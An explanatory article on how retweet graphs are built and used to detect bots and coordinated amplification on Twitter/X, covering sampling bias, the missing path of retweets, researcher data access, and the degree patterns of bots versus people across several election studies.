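# Retweet graphs as evidence of coordinated amplification: structure, heterophily and the difference between bots and people

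## Retweets, bots and coordination: the basic concepts

Coordinated amplification means using several accounts, by arrangement, to make a message on social media seem more popular than it is. On Twitter, which became X in 2023, the usual tool is the retweet (now called a repost), which shares another account's post with one's own followers. Each retweet links the account that shares a post to the account that wrote it, so researchers can combine the retweets about an election or a protest into a network, called the retweet graph, and search it for accounts that are run by software or secretly organised. Most of what they have learned comes from Twitter before 2023, when the company ended free access to its data.

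### What a retweet does, and why people fake it

A retweet can show a post to people who don't follow its author. According to X's *Repost FAQs*, a repost goes to all the followers of the account that makes it, who see the names of both the original author and the reposter. Anyone who opens the post can also see how many reposts it has and which accounts made them, though X lists only the most recent 100. If a post has 5,000 reposts, a reader cannot see who made most of them.

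Retweets may also influence what X recommends. The documentation that X (2026) published with the code of its "For You" feed describes a model that predicts, for each reader and each post, how likely the reader is to like it, reply, repost it, block the author and so on. The post's score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Reposting has a positive weight, while blocking and reporting have negative ones. The repost term is the chance that this particular reader will repost, so a thousand bought retweets do not add a thousand points to the sum. They could still help indirectly, by exposing the post to people who then respond sincerely. The May 2026 version of the code also looks up each post's engagement counts, but X does not explain in the documentation what the ranking does with them. Outsiders cannot work out how large these effects are, because X released the system's structure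 without the weights or the training data, according to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.

Manufactured retweets can bring a post a larger audience, make it look popular, or both. Accounts with no real followers can only make it look popular. Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, describes fake accounts sold as followers, which do little except follow their customers and occasionally retweet them. In politics, the aim is often to fake grassroots support, which researchers call astroturfing. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, list inflating engagement among the standard ways to do this, along with pushing aside dissenting voices and exploiting the platform's algorithms.

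Bots can make a real person's sincere opinion look more popular than it is. In August 2026, X reported a Chinese farm of about 200,000 bot accounts. About 200 of them concentrated on posting against AI data centres, according to Moon (2026) in *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* adds that they amplified posts by real US citizens.

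### A graph of five accounts

Suppose five accounts discuss a local election. Ana is a candidate, Ben is a reporter, and Cara, Dan and Eve appear to be members of the public. Over a week they retweet one another fifteen times. In the retweet graph, each account is a node, and an arrow, called an edge, runs from each account to every account it retweeted. The edge's weight is the number of times the first account retweeted the second.

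| Account | Whom it retweeted | Out-degree | Out-strength | In-degree | In-strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | nobody | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Ben | Ana once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cara | Ana three times, Ben once | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Dan | Ana six times, Ben twice, Cara once | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Eve | Ana once | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Out-degree is the number of distinct accounts that an account retweets, and in-degree is the number of distinct accounts that retweet it. Out-strength and in-strength count the retweets it makes and receives. If all nine of Dan's retweets had been of Ana, his out-strength would still be 9, but his out-degree would drop to 1. Using both measures therefore helps distinguish an account that promotes one candidate from one that shares posts indiscriminately. Every edge leaves one account and arrives at another, so total out-degree equals total in-degree (seven here),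 and total out-strength equals total in-strength.

The arrows record who wrote a post and who retweeted it, but not the route by which it travelled. Eve may have seen Ana's post only because Dan retweeted it, yet the edge runs from Eve to Ana. Twitter's free data interface identified the retweeter and the original author but no one in between, as Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025) explain in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*. Papers also differ in the direction of the arrows. Di Marco and colleagues draw them from author to retweeter, following the flow of the message, so their out-degree is in-degree under the convention in the table.

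Dan retweets more than everyone else combined, and nobody retweets him. An account built for amplification would show this pattern, but so would a keen supporter with few followers.

### Automation, coordination and inauthenticity

Dan's account might be run by a script, by one of a dozen volunteers who agreed in a chat group to push Ana's posts, or by her campaign manager under an invented identity. Journalists and researchers often use "bot" for all three, but automation, coordination and false identity are different properties. An account can have any combination of them, and each requires different evidence.

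Ferrara defines a bot as an account that software controls entirely or mostly, whatever its purpose. Early social media bots, in the late 2000s, did simple jobs such as retweeting a fixed set of sources or finding news on the web and posting it. An account that openly posts a newspaper's headlines every hour is a bot of this sort, working alone and deceiving nobody. Ferrara adds that most bots try to hide what they are, so this example is not typical. The distinction between bots and people is also not always clear, because a person can write some posts and leave the retweeting to a program.

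Accounts are coordinated when they act together by arrangement. Members of a fan community who agree to share a singer's announcement at eight o'clock are coordinated, even though each is a real person posting under their usual name. Cinelli and colleagues give fandoms as a harmless example of coordination by people, and harassment by organised trolls (hostile or deceptive accounts run mostly by people) as a harmful one.

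An agreement to coordinate leaves no direct trace in public data, so researchers define coordination by its likely result, which they can observe. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, define it as a "latent, suspicious, or remarkable similarity" between users. Such similarity is sensible to measure, but it is not the same as an agreement. Di Marco and colleagues point to people who converge on the same joke or hashtag without any plan, and their retweets can also look very similar.

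An account is inauthentic if it misrepresents who runs it, where it comes from or whom it speaks for. If someone working alone invents a retired nurse from Leeds and argues about hospitals in her name, typing every word by hand, the account is inauthentic but neither automated nor coordinated. Whether inauthenticity, automation or coordination does harm is a separate question, and Cinelli and colleagues treat harmfulness as a property of its own.

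An information operation may combine all of these. Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, defined such operations in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* as "coordinated campaigns that seek to manipulate public debate". Researchers who study retweets need labelled accounts, so they mostly need to define an operation more narrowly, as a campaign by accounts that a platform has attributed to a state or another organised actor. Di Marco and colleagues use data from such campaigns and from control accounts that discussed the same topics at the same time but had no known part in the operation. They describe the accounts on the platform's list as engaged in coordinated inauthentic behaviour. For a second dataset, in which an algorithm had picked out accounts by their similarity, they claim only coordinated behaviour, because the data do not establish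 whether the accounts were genuine.

### Bot scores and coordination in the 2019 UK election

That second dataset comes from Nizzoli and colleagues, who also tested whether automation and coordination go together. They collected about 11.3 million tweets by 1.2 million users in the month before the British general election of December 2019, and kept the 1 per cent of users who retweeted most. These 10,782 accounts had made 44.2 per cent of all the retweets. The researchers scored the similarity of every pair of accounts by the posts both had retweeted, giving more weight to posts that few others had shared. Linking accounts in this way produces a co-retweet network. They found seven communities in it. Some formed around parties, and others were small campaigns, such as Backto60, which spoke for women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age changed.

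The team then raised the similarity threshold step by step, keeping only the more tightly linked accounts, and at each step averaged the bot scores of the remaining accounts in each community. The scores came from Botometer, a machine-learning tool that rates an account from 0 (probably human) to 1 (probably automated). The averages hardly changed, although they should have risen with the threshold if coordination were mainly the work of bots. Nizzoli and colleagues call coordination and automation "almost completely uncorrelated". The exception was the community of campaigners against the loan charge, a tax on disguised pay, which had higher bot scores at every threshold and was also among the most tightly coordinated groups in the data. A study of that community alone would have suggested that coordination and automation go together.

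Small groups of activists and political antagonists were the most coordinated, more so than loyal party supporters. In Backto60, the share of accounts that Twitter later suspended fell as coordination rose, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign of a genuine grassroots campaign.

This finding rests on community averages among the heaviest retweeters, so it cannot rule out a link among the other 99 per cent of users. Bot scores also contain errors, which can make a real relationship look weaker. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (Hristakieva, Da San Martino and Conti, 2021) also compared coordination with automation scores for the same election. Cinelli and colleagues sum up the two results as "limited correlations" and "no correlations at all". Coordination and automation seem largely separate, though calling them independent would be too strong.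 Under either reading, a bot score cannot substitute for a measure of coordination.

The same applies to platforms' own checks. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* that X introduced a test in October 2026 of whether people run the profiles it suspects. This test checks for automation, so a paid worker with a phone should pass it.

### What the platforms forbid

Platforms ban certain combinations of behaviour rather than automation or coordination as such. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, as it stood in November 2026, defines inauthentic behaviour as complex deception by a network of accounts, pages or groups that the same person or people control. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a "particularly sophisticated" form of it, in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or appear genuine.

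Meta has changed this wording several times. An early version referred to multiple accounts or pages "working in concert", and a later one required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". The current standard has dropped both phrases, but Meta's security page still defines the term by the aim of manipulating public debate. Di Marco and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still quote the early version. Two papers that cite "Meta's definition" may therefore apply different tests. Fake accounts or false identities are central in every version, and none of these definitions mentions automation. Earlier versions of the standard also prohibited deceiving people about the popularity of content, as bought retweets do. The current standard prohibits deception about identity and origin instead.

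X's *Authenticity* (2025) is closer to the subject, because it deals with reposts by name. The policy forbids:

- running several accounts that engage with the same posts in order to inflate their prominence;
- arranging to exchange reposts, or paying others to inflate the numbers;
- using automation to engage with posts so as to drive traffic or attention somewhere;
- automated accounts that break X's developer rules, and fake personas used to deceive or disrupt.

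It also allows one user to run up to ten accounts for different purposes, and people to go on "authentically coordinating with others" to support or oppose a cause. If the fans described earlier agree to share an announcement because they all like the singer, that sounds like permitted coordination, but if they agree to share it to raise the count, it sounds like forbidden inflation. The retweets would be the same in both cases, and a researcher with only the graph cannot see motive, payment or who holds the passwords. Nizzoli and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody had yet managed to separate authentic from inauthentic coordination automatically.

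### From edges to effects

Suppose, then, that somebody looks at the five-account graph and concludes that a hidden campaign lifted Ana's candidacy. The argument has to get through four steps:

1. From edges to a pattern. Dan made nine retweets and received none. That much is arithmetic, but whether it is unusual depends on how other accounts in the same debate behave.
2. From the pattern to automation. This takes evidence that bots show the pattern and that people seldom do, and it depends on somebody having labelled the bots correctly in the first place.
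3. From automation to coordination. A bot can work alone, and the British activists coordinated with little sign of bots. So this step needs evidence of its own, for instance several accounts that keep picking the same obscure posts. With such evidence in hand, an investigator can skip the question of automation altogether.
4. From coordination to effect. Di Marco and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that begins only once detection is finished. Dan and eleven associates could retweet Ana all week and reach mostly one another.

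## How a political event becomes a retweet graph

Dan's nine retweets and his in-degree of zero, which the first step of that argument takes as given, depend on which posts a researcher collected and kept, and on which account the platform credits for each retweet.

### Choosing the posts

Most collections of tweets begin with a few keywords and a start and end date. For two of the six political events in *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (2018), Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues searched Twitter for "pizzagate", a conspiracy theory about a Washington restaurant, and "HungarianElection". The second keyword is English, so the graph leaves out Hungarians who argued about the vote in their own language without that tag, along with any bots that did the same.

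A researcher can collect tweets by user instead of by keyword. For a 2016 American presidential debate, the same team took users who had tweeted about the debate and used everything they posted over eleven months, about 31 tweets per user. Their keyword search for Black Lives Matter covered all of 2015 and found about two tweets per user. Twenty retweets would be remarkable for an account in the Black Lives Matter collection but probably ordinary in the debate collection, so raw activity counts from the two are not comparable.

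Other teams select posts by the links in them. Serafino, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model*, kept only tweets about the 2020 US election that linked to one of 69 news outlets. This let them trace each story to its publisher, but it left out people who argued in slogans and jokes instead of sharing news links.

If a post appeared the day before collection began, the researcher sees only its later retweets, and if it appeared on the last day, only its earliest ones. Pierri, Piccardi and Ceri (2020), in *Topology Comparison of Twitter Diffusion Networks Reliably Reveals Disinformation News*, dealt with this by keeping only news articles published after collection had started and following each for at least a week. They also dropped articles with fewer than 50 tweets. This minimum is sensible for comparing the shapes of networks,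 but it would exclude a campaign that got only 40 tweets for the article it pushed.

The graph also depends on whether the researcher collects posts as they appear or searches for them afterwards, because a later search misses posts that are no longer accessible. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, report that between 17.7 and 23.3 per cent of the TikTok posts in their study of two elections became inaccessible within weeks, and that the rate was roughly double for political content. X may lose posts at a different rate. But platforms suspend accounts for manipulation, so a late collection is likely to miss the accounts that researchers studying amplification are looking for.

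### From posts to weighted edges

Each retweet in the collected data identifies the retweeter and the original author. The researcher records each pair as a row, then merges all rows with the same pair in the same order into one edge, whose weight is the number of rows merged. Someone who posted during the event but neither retweeted anyone nor was retweeted has no edges and is usually left out of the graph.

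Merging repeated retweets into one weighted edge discards their timing. Dan's six retweets of Ana produce the same weight whether he made them over six days or in six seconds, although six in six seconds would look much more like a script. Serafino and colleagues attach an average retweet time to each edge, but they acknowledge that this loses the order of events.

Some researchers drop the weights as well. Pierri and colleagues drew a single edge of weight 1 between two accounts if one had retweeted, replied to, mentioned or quoted the other. In a graph like this, Dan's six retweets of Ana, Eve's one retweet of her and a reply calling Ana a liar all look the same.

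Sampling thins the graph further. During large events, Twitter's free streams could deliver only a sample of the matching posts. Suppose that a stream passes on each retweet with probability p, independently of the others. An edge of weight w then appears in the data with probability

1 − (1 − p)ʷ

If the stream includes a tenth of all retweets, Dan's edge to Ana, with its weight of 6, has a 47 per cent chance of appearing, while Eve's edge, with a weight of 1, has a 10 per cent chance. A researcher should expect to see one or two of the seven edges in the five-account graph, and these will tend to be the heavier ones. Evidence of coordination is more likely to be lost, because showing that two accounts retweeted the same post requires both retweets, and the chance of getting both is 1 in 100.

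Finally, most researchers filter their data. Nizzoli and colleagues kept only the most active 1 per cent of retweeters in their British election data. Serafino and colleagues instead filtered the edges of a graph with 2.96 million accounts and 27.6 million edges. They compared the edges with a null model, a randomised version of the data that shows what to expect from chance. They kept the 51 per cent of edges that stood out from this model, which removed nearly 1.2 million accounts that had no edges left.

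This kind of filter suits a study of the main channels through which news travels, but it is riskier in a search for bought retweets. One or two retweets seldom stand out from chance, so the filter could remove a thousand hired accounts that each retweeted a candidate once, along with ordinary users who rarely retweet.

### The path that the platform does not record

Even a complete, unfiltered collection does not record the route each post travelled. If Dan retweets a post by Ana, and Cara and Eve each retweet it after seeing it from Dan, the collection does not show that it reached them through Dan.

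```
RECORDED                 TRUE

Dan ───┐                 Cara ──┐
Cara ──┼──> Ana                 ├──> Dan ──> Ana
Eve ───┘                 Eve ───┘
```

| Account | Recorded out-degree | True out-degree | Recorded in-degree | True in-degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Dan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cara | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eve | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A post and its retweets form a cascade. Pierri and colleagues explain that most Twitter cascades end up as stars, with each retweeter connected directly to the author at the center.

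Both versions contain three retweets, but in the recorded one Ana gets credit for all of them and Dan for none. An account that only retweets has written nothing for others to retweet, so its recorded in-degree is always zero, however many people share posts because of it. Dan's zero in the five-account table therefore doesn't indicate how many people he reached.

Counts of retweets made are more reliable. Each retweet is made by exactly one account, so an account's out-strength is the same in both versions. Its out-degree can differ when the graph covers several posts. If Cara retweeted three of Ana's posts after seeing them from three different people, her recorded out-degree would be 1 and her true out-degree would be 3.

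It is not always clear which account led someone to retweet a post, though. X's recommendation feed can show Ana's post to Eve with no retweeter in between, and then the recorded edge is correct. Eve might also see the post from Dan, ignore it, and retweet it an hour later when Cara shares it. Even with its internal logs, a platform can't settle such cases. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) describes how Facebook's researchers linked a person who reshared a post to the friend whose reshare that person had clicked on first. The researchers admitted that they could not tell which friend to credit when someone had clicked on several reshares.

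### Guessing the path

Outside researchers have no click data, so they have to guess. One established method uses follower lists and assumes that people retweet only what the accounts they follow have shared. DeVerna and colleagues object that half or more of X's "For You" feed comes from accounts the reader does not follow. Their own method, Probabilistic Diffusion Inference, does without follower lists. For each retweet, it considers every account that had already posted or retweeted the message and draws one of them at random as the source. The draw favours accounts with many followers and accounts that shared the message recently:

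- The follower probability of a candidate is its number of followers divided by the total for all candidates.
- The recency probability is Δ^(−α) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all candidates, where Δ is the number of seconds since the candidate shared the message. A higher α favours recent sharers more strongly.
- The final probability is γ × (follower probability) + (1 − γ) × (recency probability), with γ between 0 and 1.

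Suppose Ana, who has 9,000 followers, posts at 9:00. Dan, who has 1,000, retweets her at 9:50, and Eve retweets the post at 10:00. Based on follower counts alone, Dan has a 10 per cent chance of being Eve's source. Based on recency alone, with α = 2, he has a 97 per cent chance, because he shared the post ten minutes before Eve did and Ana shared it an hour before. The combined figure is 75 per cent with γ = 0.25 and 32 per cent with γ = 0.75. Whether Dan is the likely source therefore depends on γ, and the researcher can't determine which value to use from the data.

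DeVerna and colleagues therefore tried nine combinations of α and γ on 10,000 Twitter cascades from the week before the US midterm elections of November 2022, and on 4,710 cascades from March 2024 on Bluesky, a smaller network that also has posts and reposts. For every combination, they generated 100 random versions of each graph and ranked the accounts by retweets received, which is in-strength in the convention used here. They then calculated the rank correlation between each ranking and the one from the recorded graph. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order was unchanged, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated.

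The average correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.33 on Twitter and from 0.45 to 0.61 on Bluesky. The Twitter cascades contained about 19 posts each and the Bluesky ones fewer than five, which probably explains part of the difference. The first retweeter in a cascade has only one possible source, so a short cascade has few retweets whose source must be guessed.

Much of the change in influence rankings on Twitter happens among accounts with no recorded influence. The sample's 10,000 cascades have at most 10,000 authors, so at least 92 per cent of its 128,930 accounts tie for last place in the recorded graph. Any reconstruction breaks that tie by giving some of them credit. DeVerna and colleagues found that 91 per cent of the Twitter accounts gained a little influence on average, while most of the heavily retweeted ones lost a lot.

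The lists of leading accounts also changed, which is better evidence that the problem matters. The researchers measured overlap as the number of accounts on both lists divided by the number on either. For the top 5 per cent of Twitter accounts, overlap was around 10 per cent, which means that the two lists shared fewer than one name in five. On Bluesky, overlap was at most about 33 per cent for any list shorter than the top quarter, so those lists shared at most about half their names. These figures come from one combination of settings, and the others gave similar results. The star-shaped records may therefore explain some of the concentration that Serafino and colleagues found in their filtered graph, where a thousand accounts held more than 65 per cent of the connections.

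Reconstructing the graphs also changed their communities. DeVerna and colleagues used Louvain, a standard algorithm that sorts accounts into groups with many edges inside them and few between them. Louvain is partly random, so repeated runs on the same recorded graph agreed by about 80 per cent on Twitter and 60 per cent on Bluesky. Between the recorded and reconstructed graphs, agreement fell to about 25 per cent on Twitter and 30 per cent on Bluesky. The groups were as sharply separated as before but had different members. This problem does not affect the communities that Nizzoli and colleagues found in Britain, because the team linked accounts that had retweeted the same posts, and the platform correctly records who retweeted a post, whatever route it took.

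The team also rebuilt about 28,000 rumour cascades from 2006 to 2017 that earlier researchers had reconstructed from follower lists. In cascades of 100 or more accounts, the old and new versions shared less than a fifth of their edges. Two random versions produced by the new method with identical settings overlapped about as little.

The reconstructed graphs may be no more accurate than the recorded ones. DeVerna and colleagues say they cannot validate their method because there is no ground truth to compare the reconstructions with. The low correlations show how much the results depend on the assumptions. If they had been close to 1, researchers could have ignored the missing path. A ranking of "influential" accounts from a retweet graph ranks authors, and does not show how much of their reach they owe to others.

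### What data researchers can get in late 2026

Twitter withdrew its free academic access in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In April 2026, X replaced flat plans of $200 and $5,000 with charges for each item read, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026). In July 2026, X listed prices of $0.005 per post and $0.010 per user profile or follower. In late November, X still capped pay-per-use plans at 3 million posts a month, and customers who wanted more had to negotiate an enterprise contract.

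At those rates, collecting the 11.3 million tweets in Nizzoli and colleagues' dataset would cost about $56,500 and take four monthly billing cycles. The actual cost could differ, since X's *How billing works* says that prices may vary between recent posts and the full archive. Follower lists cost more per item. Listing the followers of one account with a million followers would cost $10,000, so reconstruction from follower lists is beyond most research budgets.

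European law gives researchers a free way to get platform data. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms that reach at least 10 per cent of the EU's population, and *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists X among them. Under Article 40 of the Act, researchers can ask these platforms directly for publicly accessible data, such as posts and reposts. A smaller group of vetted researchers can also request restricted data. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains both kinds of access.

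According to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access for researchers* (2025), applicants for public data must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only what they need to study systemic risks in the EU. A study of an American election would have to show how it bears on those risks. But applicants don't need to hold a university post or be based in the EU, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

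X resisted giving researchers access to its data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the company €120 million, including €40 million for failures over researchers' access. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the campaign group Democracy Reporting International access to public data without a quota until the end of June, to study risks around the Hungarian election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the ruling, which applied only to that organisation.

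The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a general remedy accepted on 16 July 2026. X agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and stop forbidding them by contract to scrape the site (collect posts from its pages with a program). It has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission judged the plan insufficient.

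Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them, and did not rule out blocking scrapers by technical means. They also found that Instagram's research interface leaves out accounts below a certain number of followers, which alone excluded 49 per cent of the posts that their test accounts saw during two election campaigns. A similar threshold on X would ruin a study of amplification, because cheap fake accounts often have hardly any followers.

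The restricted route could in principle do more to recover the missing path, since a platform's internal records may show which posts its feed displayed to whom. This route is only just opening, and the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting with the platforms to prepare for the first requests.

Bluesky is far more open. It streams all public posts live. DeVerna and colleagues took their data from this stream. Anyone can also use the function *app.bsky.feed.getRepostedBy* to list a post's reposts without logging in. In December 2025, Bluesky introduced Tap, a tool that fetches past and new records from chosen accounts.

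Bluesky has begun to record part of the missing path. Its repost records used to hold only the original post and a time, as pub.dev's *appBskyFeedRepost top-level constant* shows. Since July 2025, users have been notified when somebody reposts a post they had reposted, according to Bluesky's *More Control Over Your Notifications*. In Parakeet's *feat: via for likes and reposts*, independent developers of Bluesky server software added a matching optional field, "via", to their stored reposts. Researchers could use this information to partly check reconstructions, which was not possible with data from March 2024. They would still learn only which repost somebody responded to, not how many others that person had already scrolled past.

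## Who retweets and who is retweeted: degree patterns of bots and people

Whether Dan's nine retweets and in-degree of zero are suspicious depends on how many retweets ordinary accounts make and receive during a political event.

### Most accounts receive no retweets

Tien, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Online reactions to the 2017 'Unite the Right' rally in Charlottesville*, collected tweets with the hashtag #Charlottesville in the days after the violent far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Their retweet graph had 221,137 accounts and 376,978 retweets. About 94 per cent of the accounts received no retweets, while one congressman's account received 16,180. The most active retweeter made 141. Accounts made and received the same average number of retweets, 1.70, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 69.22 for retweets received and 4.89 for retweets made.

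The pattern is similar in a longer and broader debate. In *Beyond Direct Retweets*, Maggioni, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) analysed two months of Italian tweets about Covid-19 from early 2020. Of the 308,243 accounts, 80 per cent received no retweets, and 48 per cent retweeted exactly one other account. Only 1.3 per cent of the edges had a matching edge in the opposite direction. Dan's in-degree of zero is therefore almost worthless as a sign of automation, because at least four-fifths of the accounts in these debates share it.

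Distributions like these are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values turn up far more often than they would in a bell curve. Researchers often describe the tail with a power law, in which the share of accounts with degree k is proportional to

k^(−α)

A smaller α means more extreme values. For a general Twitter retweet graph, *Aggregate Characterization of User Behavior in Twitter* (2014) gives an α of 2.2 for in-degree and 3.75 for out-degree. With these exponents, the number of accounts with at least a given degree falls by a factor of about 16 for each tenfold rise in in-degree and about 560 for each tenfold rise in out-degree. *Recurrent patterns of user behavior in different electoral campaigns* (2026) also reports a smaller α for in-degree than for out-degree in the Spanish general elections of 2015 and 2016.

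An author can receive thousands of retweets for one post with no further effort, but making each retweet takes a person a moment of attention. Fatigue and boredom don't limit a program, so out-strength (the number of retweets an account makes) is a more promising place to look for bots than in-strength (the number it receives).

### The amplifier profile and the people who fit it

An account that exists to promote others should have a high out-strength, a low in-strength and few original posts. The number of original posts has to come from the account's timeline, because the retweet graph omits posts that nobody retweeted.

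*An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017) reports that bots, on average, posted more than people did and relied far more heavily on retweeting. The evidence on in-strength, the number of retweets an account receives, is less settled. According to the review *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media*, some researchers found that people receive more retweets than bots, but many others did not.

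Many people also retweet heavily. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) studied a panel of 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter during the 2020 presidential election. The 2,107 supersharers, 0.3 per cent of the panel, posted 80 per cent of its links to fake news sites. Retweets made up 74.7 per cent of the average supersharer's posts, compared with 32.7 per cent for the whole panel.

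Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found little evidence that most supersharers were bots, although the activity looks automated and earlier researchers had suspected it was. Using Botometer and manual labelling, they put the share of bots among supersharers at no more than 7.1 per cent. The supersharers, whose average age was 58, did not differ significantly from other voters in their posting times or session lengths, and they were no more likely to use apps that support automation. The researchers cannot rule out more sophisticated software, but they think that most supersharers retweeted by hand.

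Supersharers did not fully match the profile, since other voters engaged with their posts more than with posts by the comparison groups. A devoted fan with no audience would match it better. Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2021) ask in *Characterizing Retweet Bots* what separates a retweet bot from a football supporter who uses an account only to retweet the club.

### Accounts that sell retweets

Elmas and colleagues compared the timelines of 862 accounts that had almost certainly retweeted for money with those of 27,622 accounts that other researchers had labelled as human. The paid accounts came from an earlier experiment by Golbeck, who had posted deliberately dull tweets from a fake account with no followers, then bought 100 retweets for each from online vendors. The 862 were the retweeting accounts that were still unsuspended three and a half years later.

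| | Accounts that sold retweets | Human accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Retweets as a share of all posts | 91% | 34% |
| Average posts per day | 12.2 | 9.7 |
| Average posts on the busiest day | about 40 | about 60 |
| Accounts that ever posted at least 50 times in a day | 16% | 42% |
| Distinct accounts retweeted, per retweet made | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The paid accounts wrote little of their own, as expected, and 58 per cent of them received no retweets. But they did not post especially often. Some researchers have used 50 posts a day as a threshold for identifying bots, and people exceeded it far more often than these accounts did. The vendors may have capped the daily volume or had too few orders.

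The last row gives the ratio of out-degree to out-strength, which would be close to zero for a bot that worked for a single client. Some earlier studies found bots that served one account or a handful, but the bots here served whoever had paid recently, so they spread their retweets about as widely as people do. They differed from people in their timing, which degrees don't measure. On posts that only bots had promoted, retweets arrived an average of 3.4 seconds apart, compared with 1,469 seconds for posts that human accounts had retweeted.

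Many of the 862 accounts seem to have belonged to real people whose passwords had been stolen, and at least 33 owners posted that they had been hacked. Nearly all of the 862 were active between March and August 2017, and the number in use fell from 379 to 17 overnight on 26 August. A stolen account might look like a person in a graph of the 2016 election and an amplifier in a graph of July 2017, because its degree reflects only the period when the data were collected.

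Twitter had failed to suspend these accounts, so they may be unusually inconspicuous. The team also found 5,332 suspended accounts that had retweeted the vendors' other customers. Of these, 70 per cent were created within four days in October 2013, which suggests that they were made in bulk rather than taken over with stolen passwords.

### Bots in the first Trump impeachment

For *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* (2022), Rossetti and Zaman collected 67.7 million tweets about the impeachment from 3.6 million users between December 2019 and March 2020. They labelled 24,150 accounts as bots. These accounts made up 0.67 per cent of users (rounded to 1 per cent in the paper) but posted 31 per cent of the tweets.

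They also identified supporters of QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory, by looking for its hashtags in profile descriptions. Bots made up almost 10 per cent of this group.

| Group | Accounts | Tweets | Tweets per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, other than QAnon supporters | 3,553,469 | 43.8 million | 12 |
| People who supported QAnon | 22,926 | 2.8 million | 124 |
| Bots, other than QAnon supporters | 21,716 | 19.1 million | 880 |
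| Bots that supported QAnon | 2,434 | 1.9 million | 780 |

A bot in this study posted about 66 times as much as a person. How far that is a discovery depends on how Rossetti and Zaman decided which accounts were bots:

1. They built a separate retweet graph for each day.
2. They ran the algorithm of Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues on it. This estimates the probability that each account is a bot from the pattern of retweets alone, without reading any posts.
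3. Most accounts scored near 0.5, meaning that the algorithm could not tell. A separate cluster scored above 0.8, and the researchers labelled these accounts as bots.
4. An account that passed 0.8 on any single day counted as a bot for the entire period. All the others counted as human.

Rossetti and Zaman use "bot" to mean an account that retweets at an unusually high rate, and their algorithm looks for excessive retweeting. Accounts selected this way should produce a large share of the tweets. In Nizzoli and colleagues' British data, the top 1 per cent of retweeters, chosen by activity alone, made 44 per cent of all retweets. So the 31 per cent is good evidence that a tiny group dominated the impeachment debate, but weak evidence that the group was automated.

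The single-day rule adds to the problem. Rossetti and Zaman defend it because a bot can easily imitate a person's quiet day, while a person can hardly imitate a bot's busy one. But if a committed activist has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing 0.8 on any given day, and the days are independent, the chance of passing at least once in 100 active days is almost 10 per cent.

They compared their labels for about 7,500 accounts with Botometer's scores, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.79 for Botometer's overall score and 0.93 for its "astroturf" score, which they take to capture hyperactive political bots. The two tools agree fairly well, but this does not show that software ran the accounts, since both tools could be detecting the same frantic activity.

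The accounts that bots retweeted most were already prominent. Donald Trump received 765,512 retweets from pro-Trump bots, more than twice as many as the next account. Anti-Trump bots spread their retweets more evenly across political commentators, and the ten accounts they retweeted most each received between about 92,000 and 240,000.

### A follower edge is not a retweet edge

Rossetti and Zaman also mapped who followed whom, recording up to 2,000 followed accounts per user. Among QAnon supporters, they describe a core of bots linked to one another, surrounded by people linked to the bots but not to other people. They infer that the bots supplied content and the people mainly consumed it.

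This is a follower graph, so it does not show whether people amplify bots. A follower edge records only a subscription, which may be years old, and the subscriber may never look at the posts. A retweet edge records something the account did during the event.

The same account can be central in the follower network and have a low in-degree in the retweet graph. If Dan had 5,000 followers and only retweeted Ana, he would be a hub in the follower network, because his retweets would go out to all 5,000, but his in-degree in the retweet graph would be zero. Similarly, the QAnon bots could have been central distributors even if they received hardly any retweets.

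### Three conversations in 2016

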